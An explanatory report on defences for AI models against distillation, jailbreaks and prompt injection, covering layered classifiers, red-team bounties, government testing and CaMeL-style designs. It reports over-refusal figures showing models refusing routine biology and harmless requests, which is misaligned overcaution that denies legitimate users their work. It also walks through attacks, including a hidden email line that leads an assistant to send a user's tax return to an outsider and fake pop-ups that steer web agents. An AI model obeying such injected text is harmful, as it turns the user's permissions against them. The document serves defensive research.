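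Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that distillers now collect 90 to 99 percent less data. The true reduction may be smaller, because Anthropic can count only the distillers it detects. An incomplete defence is still more useful here than against jailbreaks, because a distiller needs a large number of answers, while one working jailbreak may be enough to do harm. Blocking 99 percent of those answers could make a distillation campaign far more expensive.

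The bigger weakness of hiding a model's reasoning is that a copier can still train a good model on summaries of it. Anthropic tested this by training models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8, as 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. A copy trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on a programming benchmark, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent.

The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a method for generating reasoning that is less useful for training a copy. In a talk on the paper, the speaker reported that the method cut a copy's accuracy from 62 to about 45 percent when the original model's accuracy was 80 percent. The speaker expected that copiers could get around it by filtering the text.

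The defences also burden honest customers. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one request in 1,000, but the company now charges for blocked requests, including those blocked by mistake. It says it has also given up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away. O'Shei objects that customers need the hidden reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong, and that without it a bad process can run for longer.

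No defence against model copying, or model extraction, is comparable to differential privacy. A developer can hide the influence of one record among billions and still have a fairly useful model, because the model doesn't depend on that record. The developer can't hide a model's abilities in the same way, because customers pay to use them and every useful answer reveals a little of them. NIST's taxonomy, last revised in March 2025, classes model extraction as a privacy attack alongside membership inference and data reconstruction. But Vassilev and colleagues explain that differential privacy gives no guarantee against it, because differential privacy protects the training data, not the model.

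Companies must therefore keep distinguishing copiers from customers, which they can do only for traffic they can see. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that a copier can also buy conversations that other people have already had with the model.

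## Jailbreaks: what safeguards stop and what gets through

Unlike copying, a jailbreak can do its harm in a single conversation, so the best-defended chatbots check each one in several ways.

### One request through the system

Suppose a user wants help making a chemical weapon and disguises the request as something innocent.

An input filter is a classifier, often a smaller language model, that checks the user's message before the main model answers. It catches harmful requests that are stated plainly or disguised in familiar ways. It can miss a request that the user has scattered through harmless text, because the pieces don't look harmful until the main model puts them together.

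The model itself may then refuse, because its developer trained it to decline such requests. Refusal training adds almost nothing to running costs and works well when the request is undisguised, but it is much weaker against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 86 percent of a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks worked on a version of Claude that had no other protection.

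Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it. Gleave's testers found this layer hard to get around. The monitor has less evidence when the model answers without reasoning first, or when the user spreads a project over many questions that each look harmless.

Another kind of monitor, called a probe, reads the model's internal state. A model calculates thousands of numbers as it processes each token, and the probe uses a weighted sum of them to score how harmful the exchange looks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. This makes it practical to run a probe on every conversation. The team trained its probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that a harmless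 exchange wouldn't be flagged because of one odd word. Even so, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

Finally, an output filter checks the answer as the model writes it, and can cut it off partway. A recognisably harmful answer will set the filter off, however cleverly the user disguised the question. But the user can ask for the answer in an agreed code, and the coded answer may look harmless to a filter that doesn't have access to the question.

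### How much the layers add to one another

Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of prompts that people had written to beat an early version of their filters. With no safeguards, 16 percent of the prompts got a harmful answer. The figure is low, probably because people had reworded their questions so heavily that many no longer asked for anything harmful. Refusal training cut the rate to 14 percent, an input filter to 2 percent, and an output filter to 0.5 percent.

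The input filter let through one in seven of the attacks that had beaten refusal training, and the output filter let through one in four of those. If the output filter were as good as the input filter and failed independently, about 0.3 percent of the prompts would have succeeded, rather than the measured 0.5 percent. The difference could mean that the two filters tend to miss the same attacks, or that the output filter is weaker.

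The difference between independent and overlapping failures can be very large. If two filters each miss a share p of attacks, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that gets past both is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two filters each miss 10 percent of attacks and their failures are independent, 1 percent of attacks get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their failures, 5.5 percent get past both. With a correlation of 1, 10 percent do, so the second filter adds nothing.

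Adding more filters doesn't necessarily help, because some attacks may fool all of them. Three independent filters that each miss 10 percent of attacks would together miss one in 1,000. But suppose 5 percent of attacks fool every filter, and each filter also misses about 5 percent of the rest at random, so that it still misses about 10 percent overall. Three such filters would together miss about 5 percent of attacks, and using thirty would not noticeably lower that rate.

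There are good reasons to expect the layers to miss the same attacks. A company may train all its filters on the same examples. The filters are also usually weaker models than the one they protect, and the UK AI Security Institute warns that a user and a capable model could converse in a language or code that the weaker monitor doesn't understand. Attackers also search for inputs that fool all the layers at once, so the layers' failures are probably more correlated on new attacks than measurements on old attacks suggest.

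Defence layers that use different information should overlap less. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, although all three were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with a small classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than a pair of separate classifiers that used more compute.

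One safeguard can make up for a weakness in another, as happened in tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest flagship model. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tested versions of the model before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version with its biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, while versions with the full production safeguards refused every time. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all the requests even without the classifiers. If OpenAI had released the early version, the classifiers would have been the main protection on this task. A fixed benchmark can't show how long they would have held up against someone trying to get past them.

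### Constitutional Classifiers, first version

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. The name comes from the constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research, gives the example of a list that permits recipes for mustard and forbids recipes for mustard gas. Training then has three steps:

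1. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category on the list, with harmful and harmless answers to each.
2. Other programs translate and reword this material and add known jailbreak styles. A model also invents new attacks.
3. Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results, along with ordinary harmless requests that teach them what to leave alone.

If a new kind of misuse appears, staff can change the list and generate fresh training data without waiting for real examples. The output classifier learns to predict, after every token, whether the whole answer will be harmful.

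Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype with a bounty programme. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nine reports contained answers with that much detail to more than six questions.

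One reported jailbreak had seemed to succeed completely, but the cause was a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens of an answer after the output filter had flagged it. Errors like this can let text through even when the classifier works perfectly.

The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic to Claude, which made it unsuitable for commercial use. An improved version, designed to block help with chemical weapons, cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. It raised refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model.

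In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get past its filters and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. The filters held for the first five days. In the last two, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

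Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though it would normally investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and retrain the classifiers. Both points are fair, but the challenge still shows that the filters could be broken in early 2025, although beating them completely took far more effort than beating refusal training.

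Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues argue that a beginner needs reliable help with nearly every step of a complicated project. Their best attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If each of ten necessary steps had an independent 60 percent chance of a full answer, the chance of full answers to all ten would be 0.6 percent.

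That argument is good for beginners but much weaker for someone with training, who may be stuck on one step and can fill other gaps from textbooks. The steps also aren't independent, and an attacker can retry the ones that failed. Willison's objection therefore still applies to skilled attackers, who are also the most likely to complete such a project.

### The second version

By January 2026 Anthropic had found two weaknesses in the first design, both caused by filtering inputs and outputs separately. Attackers could hide a request in fragments that the input filter didn't detect, and they could get the model to disguise its answer so that the output filter didn't flag it.

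Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together. This worked better but used 50 percent more compute, so they first screened exchanges with a classifier that needed less compute and sent only some for further checking. In the final design, a probe does this screening and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

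| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost, first version = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The biggest gain is in cost. Sharma and colleagues reported that the first version added about 24 percent to the cost of running the model. The final version adds less than 1 percent, which makes it much easier for a company to protect every conversation.

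The gain in security is harder to establish. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four. But a system no better than the first would still produce one or none more than 10 percent of the time by chance. The two intermediate designs had nearly identical rates, and one jailbreak is too little evidence to say whether the final design beats them.

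Cunningham and colleagues also report that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning one that gets answers to all eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. People did find a "serious" jailbreak, which gets answers to at least six of the eight. That is 75 percent, which roughly meets FAR.AI's bar for a universal jailbreak.

Participants in the bounty programme weren't the strongest attackers either. None of them found a universal jailbreak for the third design in the table, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated search that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

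### What government testers found

By December 2025, the UK institute had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested. In its tests for biological misuse, a publicly known attack broke one model's safeguards in 10 minutes, but a model released six months later took over seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak.

Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects, which is why Davies could report 5 hours for it and only 10 minutes for other kinds of harm on the same model. For the newest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. Even within a protected subject, some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. (On open-weight models, users can cheaply remove the refusal training and switch off the filters.)

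More capable models weren't much safer. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, and found that differences in capability explained only about 10 percent of the differences in resistance. So a company can't expect the problem to disappear as its models improve, and has to build safeguards for each subject.

The 2026 results suggest that this investment is spreading beyond biology. In May, The New York Times reported that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, much longer than the 10 minutes Davies had reported for subjects other than biology, though the models and requests were different. The institute's testing is also part of the defence, because it finds vulnerabilities that companies can fix. AISI says its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered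 dozens of them.

These results fit with FAR.AI's July 2026 test, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, in which fixed attacks failed to produce a universal jailbreak for either of the two strongest models. The best safeguards seem to stop most known attacks on the subjects they cover. But skilled people and adaptive programs can break them given hours or days, and nobody has shown that any safeguard withstands such attackers.

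### Gray Swan's figures for November 2026

Gray Swan runs two benchmarks of jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, and has tested 54 models on each. The figures for three models released in November 2026 are:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Each figure is the chance that a single attempt jailbreaks the model, not the share of attackers who succeed or the share of requests the model will answer. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 34 attempts on average to get one answer about biological weapons from Astra, and about 71 to get one about chemical weapons.

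The same average success rate can describe very different dangers. A tester might try 100 attacks on ten requests each and succeed in 29 of the 1,000 attempts. Those successes could come from three attacks that work on nearly every request, and an attacker who found one of them could complete a whole project with it. Or 29 different attacks might each work once, in which case the attacker would have to search again for every new question, giving a monitor many more chances to notice.

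Gray Swan tested GPT-6.2 Astra, as it did Opus 4.5, with attacks from public contests, so an attacker who studied Astra specifically would probably succeed more than 1.4 percent of the time. In the company's late-November contest, where people attacked live, attacks succeeded in 0.3 percent of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and 11.4 percent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. Each message counted as an attempt in the contest, but an attack in the benchmarks can run over several messages, so the 0.3 and 1.4 percent figures aren't comparable.

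There is also no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI. How two models rank on the same test is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

### The cost to harmless users

Any filter can stop more attacks if its owner sets it to block more requests. Anthropic's prototype, which blocked 44 percent of requests, is an extreme case, but every product involves the same choice.

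Very few people want help with weapons, so most of the requests a filter blocks will be harmless even if the filter rarely makes mistakes. Suppose one request in 100,000 is a real attempt. A filter that blocks 0.05 percent of traffic will stop 500 of every million requests. At most ten of those can be real attempts, so at least 98 percent of the blocked requests come from people who meant no harm.

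The people whose requests are mistakenly blocked are mostly scientists and students. If 1 percent of all requests concern biology and all the mistaken blocks fall on those requests, an overall rate of 0.05 percent becomes 5 percent for biology. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in chemistry, where their filters increased mistaken refusals more than in ordinary conversation.

Most of the second version's improvement on this measure didn't come from its new architecture. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent reported in 2025, but when they rebuilt the older design and measured it again, it refused only 0.073 percent of traffic.

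Biologists who use AI agents face much higher refusal rates. The software company LatchBio gave agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a biological hazard. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that the 16 combinations of model and software refused between 7 and 74 percent of the routine tasks. They refused between 1 and 62 percent of the hazardous tasks, so more than a third of those went unrefused even with the most cautious combination.

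This is a worse trade-off than the figures for Anthropic's filters suggest, mainly because the tasks differ. Someone who asks how to make a weapon reveals their aim, but a hazardous experiment can look almost the same as a legitimate one. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* points out that methods for making vaccines can also help to engineer something dangerous. It also found that models' scores change from one day to the next, which is evidence that companies keep adjusting their safeguards, so a published refusal rate may be out of date within weeks.

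The same tension appeared when Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests on more than 120 language models in *aiXamine*. Models with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless requests, and one scored 99.3 out of 100 for safety while refusing a third of the harmless requests in the test. Many of those requests were written to sound dangerous, so an ordinary user would meet fewer refusals. But a model judged only on safety can still score well by refusing too much.

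### Whether jailbroken answers are worth having

A jailbreak might get past every layer of defence and still produce a poor answer, because the model may make more mistakes when it also has to decode a disguised question or keep up a role. If this loss of accuracy were large and reliable, it would itself be a safeguard.

It's hard to measure on real weapons questions, because few people can judge the answers and nobody should test them. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way around this. They took harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and made models refuse them. In one version, they trained models to treat mathematics as forbidden. In another, they reworded sums to be about counting bombs, which set off the model's existing refusals. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The tax is the share of accuracy that the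 jailbreak destroys:

tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ accuracy without safeguards

If a model normally gets 90 percent of questions right but only 45 percent when jailbroken, the jailbreak tax is 50 percent. The calculation leaves out refusals, so a failed jailbreak doesn't count as a wrong answer.

Across eight kinds of jailbreak, accuracy on mathematics fell by as much as 92 percent. The largest drops came from attacks in which another model rewrote the request, while some attacks that succeeded just as often barely reduced accuracy. The drops were no smaller in larger models.

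Some later attacks on Anthropic's first filters also made the model much less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with hard multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one attack and 32.3 percent with the other. Guessing would have scored about 25 percent, so the second attack left very little of the model's ability to answer these questions.

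This protection has since faded in the strongest models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced people attacking real safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy when jailbroken, while Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning at maximum effort, lost 7.7 percent. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

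The main reason seems to be that better models can decode the disguises. Opus 4.5 decoded several that Haiku 4.5 could not, and success at decoding correlated closely with answering correctly. Performance still fell more on tasks that need long reasoning than on tasks that need recall. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8 percent on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0 percent on the one that needed the least.

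Zhu and colleagues may slightly understate the loss, because they tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score for each combination of jailbreak and benchmark. An attacker without the correct answers couldn't do this directly, but could practise on questions with known answers. Multiple-choice tests also don't show whether a model can write a complete and usable set of instructions.

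However, the average accuracy losses overstate the obstacle to attackers, who can choose a jailbreak that reduces accuracy only slightly. Elaborate disguises often got past Anthropic's classifier but reduced the models' accuracy by about a third. The automated search announced in February evaded the classifier on 92 to 100 percent of test prompts and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2 percent. The UK institute also reports that its universal jailbreaks yield answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

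Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax, the performance a model loses when jailbroken, in arguing that a model is safe. All of them work at Anthropic, which would benefit from the opposite conclusion, so their result is more credible than a company's praise of its own filters would be. The tax may persist longest on tasks that take many steps. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost an average of 40 percent of its performance on an agent task under a selection of the jailbreaks.

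## Prompt injection: training the model and limiting what it can do

Someone attempting a jailbreak can lose an account for trying. A prompt injection doesn't even require an account, because somebody else's assistant reads it.

### How one email can take over an assistant

Suppose an AI assistant can read a user's email and files and send messages. The user asks it to find the invoice number in their accountant's latest email and send the accountant that invoice. The email includes a forwarded message from a supplier. The supplier has added an instruction, in white text the user can't see, to send last year's tax return to an outside address.

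In an ordinary assistant, the attack would go like this:

1. The software around the model puts the developer's instructions, the user's request and a list of tools into one long text. The model responds with a call to the tool that fetches the email.
2. The software adds the email to the end of that text, white line included.
3. The model continues the text. If the hidden line works, the continuation includes one call that opens the tax return and another that sends it.
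4. The software runs both calls, because they are correctly formed and the user has given the assistant permission to read files and send email.

None of this software has a bug. The supplier couldn't open the user's files, but the assistant could, and it used the user's permissions for the supplier's purposes.

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. Developers insert special markers to show which words came from the user and which from an email, and they train the model to give the user's words priority. But the markers are tokens too, and training gives the model only a strong tendency to follow them.

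Databases once had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a box meant for something like a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the name separately, so the database determines what to do before it handles anything the attacker wrote. A language model has no equivalent step because it processes the request and the email in the same calculation.

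Telling the model to ignore every instruction in an email wouldn't work either. If the accountant writes "please use our new address", the user probably wants the assistant to use it. The model has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement.

### Making the model resist

Developers can mark untrusted text more clearly, screen it with a detector, or train the model on examples of attacks. Nasr and colleagues broke published defences of all three kinds in 2025, but companies have since put much more effort into training. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used its prompt injections to train GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (August 2026) reported that about 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded when typed straight into the chat, compared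 with 3.77 percent when hidden in material that an agent was processing.

Detectors often miss injections that don't look like commands. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested a detector that looks for suspicious wording on 8,276 attacks from three public collections. It caught about 92 percent of attacks containing an open instruction to disregard the model's existing instructions, but only 35 to 45 percent of the subtle ones. A second detector, which compares text with known attacks and allows for synonyms, caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none after the attacker took its word lists into account. These are small tests by an independent researcher, but they fit the earlier results.

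He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested seven published defences on AgentDojo against the benchmark's static attacks and six adaptive attacks that could observe only the agent's behaviour. For each defence, they recorded the success rate of the most damaging attack. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the average of these rates rose from 21.7 percent with static attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

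The comparison isn't quite fair, because the static attacks were tested on all 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40, which He and colleagues chose from cases where the model was vulnerable. If only half of the 420 cases were vulnerable, the static attacks would have succeeded in about 43 percent of those, and adaptation would have added nothing. But choosing easier cases can't explain the whole difference, because the increase was too large for some of the defences that did best against static attacks. The attack success rates against them rose from low levels to as much as 50 percent when the attacks were adaptive.

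He and colleagues think these defences fail because they check whether text looks like an injection, and an attacker can keep rewording the text. The user's request stays the same, so the team trained a model to reason before each step about whether its next action follows from that request. They also rewarded the attacker used in training for finding varied attacks, since an attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat one trick. With this defence, called RETA, each of the six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10 percent of the time, and the average success rates were 2.92 percent on one model and 3.75 percent on the other. The results are promising, but only RETA's designers have tested the defence.

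They also measured whether the agent finished the user's task while under attack. This matters more for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. An assistant that stops work whenever it sees something suspicious keeps the tax return safe, but anyone who can send an email can then stop it from working.

### Web agents and ordinary-looking pop-ups

Web-browsing agents face attacks that contain no suspicious wording. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, put pop-ups on copies of ten real websites, including Amazon and Booking. Each pop-up looked like a routine notice, such as a session-expiry message or a check that the visitor is human. Its button led to a file download, a fake sign-in page or a request for permissions, and the destination appeared only in the page's code.

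The experiments used two kinds of agent, both running on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. One received only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and links. For each defence, an attacking model could revise a pop-up for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence. An attack succeeded if the agent completed the harmful step, such as typing something into the fake sign-in page, before the defence raised an alarm.

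The adaptive attacks succeeded about 92 percent of the time on average against both kinds of agent, but most of the defences had provided no protection even against the original fixed pop-ups. With no defence, those pop-ups succeeded 89 percent of the time against the agent that gets the list and 92 percent against the one that sees only screenshots. Averaged over the defences, the fixed pop-ups still succeeded about 80 percent of the time.

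| Defence | Agent with list of links: fixed | Agent with list of links: adaptive | Screenshots only: fixed | Screenshots only: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | Not tested | 92.0% | Not tested |
| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the task | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
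| Examples of careful behaviour in the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

SnapGuard shows how a defence can appear effective by accident. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on how visually complex the screenshot was, and the test pages happened to have plain borders. Most of the protection disappeared once the attacker could change the background.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages, which cut successful attacks to zero. But the retrained detector raised false alarms on 39 percent of harmless pop-ups with one kind of agent and 77 percent with the other. The zero success rate also seems to be for the fixed pop-ups, since the paper compares it with their rates, so the retrained detector might not stop new attacks adapted to it.

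Pages that the attacker had developed against Qwen also worked unchanged on two other open-weight models, succeeding between 84 and 95 percent of the time. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a free model and then use it against others, at least those of a similar size. The study doesn't show how well the attacks would work on the much larger models in commercial products.

### Limiting what the model can do

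Designers can instead assume that some injections will fool the model, and limit the damage. The simplest way is to remove permissions, since an assistant that can't send anything outside the company can't email the tax return to a stranger. Willison discusses a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and 13 colleagues that collects designs of this kind, all of which limit the tasks an agent can do.

Asking the user to confirm risky steps gives up less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which agents did office work full of ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. With a policy that listed when to ask for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 7.4 percent. GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 6.8 to 4.3 percent, and its rate of data leaks didn't improve. The test measured the agents' mistakes rather than their resistance to attacks. The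 policy is part of the model's instructions, so an injection that takes control of the model might stop it from asking. A confirmation step in ordinary code doesn't have that weakness, though users who see dozens of requests a day may approve them without reading.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which a team from Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, goes furthest in this direction. It builds on an earlier idea of Willison's, to use one model for planning and another for reading untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called it an exception to two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes its parts. They would handle the invoice request as follows:

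1. A planning model sees the user's request and the list of tools, but not the email. It writes a short program: fetch the accountant's latest email, extract the invoice number, open the invoice with that number, and send it to the accountant's address in the user's contacts.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches labels that record where the text came from and who may read it.
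3. The interpreter gives the email to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools, and asks for the invoice number. The hidden line reaches this model and may fool it.
4. The interpreter stores the answer as a labelled value. The planning model never sees it.
5. Before sending the invoice, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy, for example that the recipient must be someone allowed to read the file.

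The supplier's hidden instruction fails because no step in the program sends a tax return to an outside address, and nothing in the email can add one. At most, the instruction can change the answer in step 3, so that the assistant looks for the wrong invoice.

The labels matter when an attacker can do harm with a wrong value. If the user had asked the assistant to send the invoice to whatever address the email gave, the supplier could have chosen the address. The plan would run as written but send the invoice to the wrong person. Labels mark the address as coming from an untrusted email, so the interpreter can block the action or prompt the user.

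*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) states the guarantee mathematically. Changing data that is labelled untrusted cannot affect any value that counts as trusted. An attacker could replace the email with any text, and the trusted parts of the program would produce the same results. This also shows why CaMeL needs two models. In an ordinary assistant, everything the model writes after reading the email could reflect the attacker's influence, so a rule against sending untrusted text would block every message.

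This guarantee comes close to a certified defence because it holds however sophisticated the injection is and however easily it manipulates the quarantined model. It depends on three conditions: the interpreter has no bugs, the labels and policies are correct, and the user makes an honest request.

### What CaMeL costs and what it leaves open

CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. That loss is modest, but AgentDojo suits CaMeL's design. The benchmark's tools have clear names and purposes, so the planning model can work out most steps in advance.

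Planning without looking is much harder when a model uses a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out in advance what to do in each situation that might come up. The average plan had 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models. That figure may overstate how well the system works, because the team counted a task as done if any of several attempts succeeded.

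The branches also give attackers a new target. A plan for browsing will usually include a step such as "if there is a cookie notice, close it". Foerster and colleagues showed that an advertisement made to look like a cookie notice could get the agent to click through to the attacker's site. This doesn't violate CaMeL's guarantee, because closing a cookie notice was part of the plan. Policies can't easily prevent it, because a click at a given point on the screen may close a notice, delete a file or open a malicious site. The team tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code, and asking a second model to check the first. They also designed an attack to get around each check, and they expect any defence against such attacks to work only some of the time.

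CaMeL also can't handle a request such as "do whatever the accountant asks in this email", because the steps depend on text that the planning model isn't allowed to see. It doesn't guarantee accurate answers either. If the user wants a summary of the email, the hidden line can still distort the summary.

Companies increasingly have agents work together, which gives injections more ways to spread. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) considers a case where one agent reads an injection in a database and passes it to another. The guarantee holds only if the second agent treats the first agent's report as untrusted too.

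Nasr's team and He's team both left designs like CaMeL out of their tests, so the case for these designs rests mainly on reasoning about how they work. That reasoning is good support for the guarantee itself, but it is a poor way to judge what the guarantee doesn't cover, and Foerster's team found weaknesses there fairly easily.

### An output filter with a perfect score

Ordinary code can also protect secrets. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid three secrets, such as an access token, in the developer's instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacking model then sent ten prompts per round for up to 500 rounds, and built on whatever had worked best. The team tried nine configurations, from no defence to all the defences combined. Every defence that they ran alone gave way within 277 rounds, except for an output filter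 that blocked any answer containing text from the instructions. The two configurations with this filter had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000, so the total may be wrong.)

The result is real but covers very little. The filter and the scoring program both looked for exact pieces of the instructions, so the filter would have blocked almost anything the program could count as a leak. An answer that encoded or paraphrased a secret could have passed both. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this.

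The claim that only output filtering withstood the attacks is also a little too strong. Without the filter, the other defences together let through 23 leaks in 5,000 attacks, but the worst leak scored 0.10, and a single complete secret would have scored 0.30. The combined defences therefore leaked fragments of the instructions, or the chatbot's name, but apparently no secrets.

More importantly, the task is much easier than protecting an email assistant. The developer knows the three secrets in advance and never wants any of them to appear in an answer, so a program can search for them. An email assistant's user sometimes wants it to send a file, and a program can't use a list of forbidden words to detect when they don't. Also, the attacker in this test was the user, not an outsider.

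Several members of the team work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product. The team's most useful advice, which doesn't depend on any product, is to keep secrets out of a model's instructions so that the model can't reveal them.

### Why product figures are so much lower

Companies report far lower attack success rates for their own models than these studies do. The figures below come from OpenAI, Anthropic and press accounts of their documents.

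| Model | Test | What the rate counts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacker | Each attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | Each attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's benchmark | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's benchmark | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | At least one success in 15 attempts | 2.8% |
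| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | At least one success in 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, browsing, model alone | Anthropic's adaptive attacker | Each attack | 8.0% |
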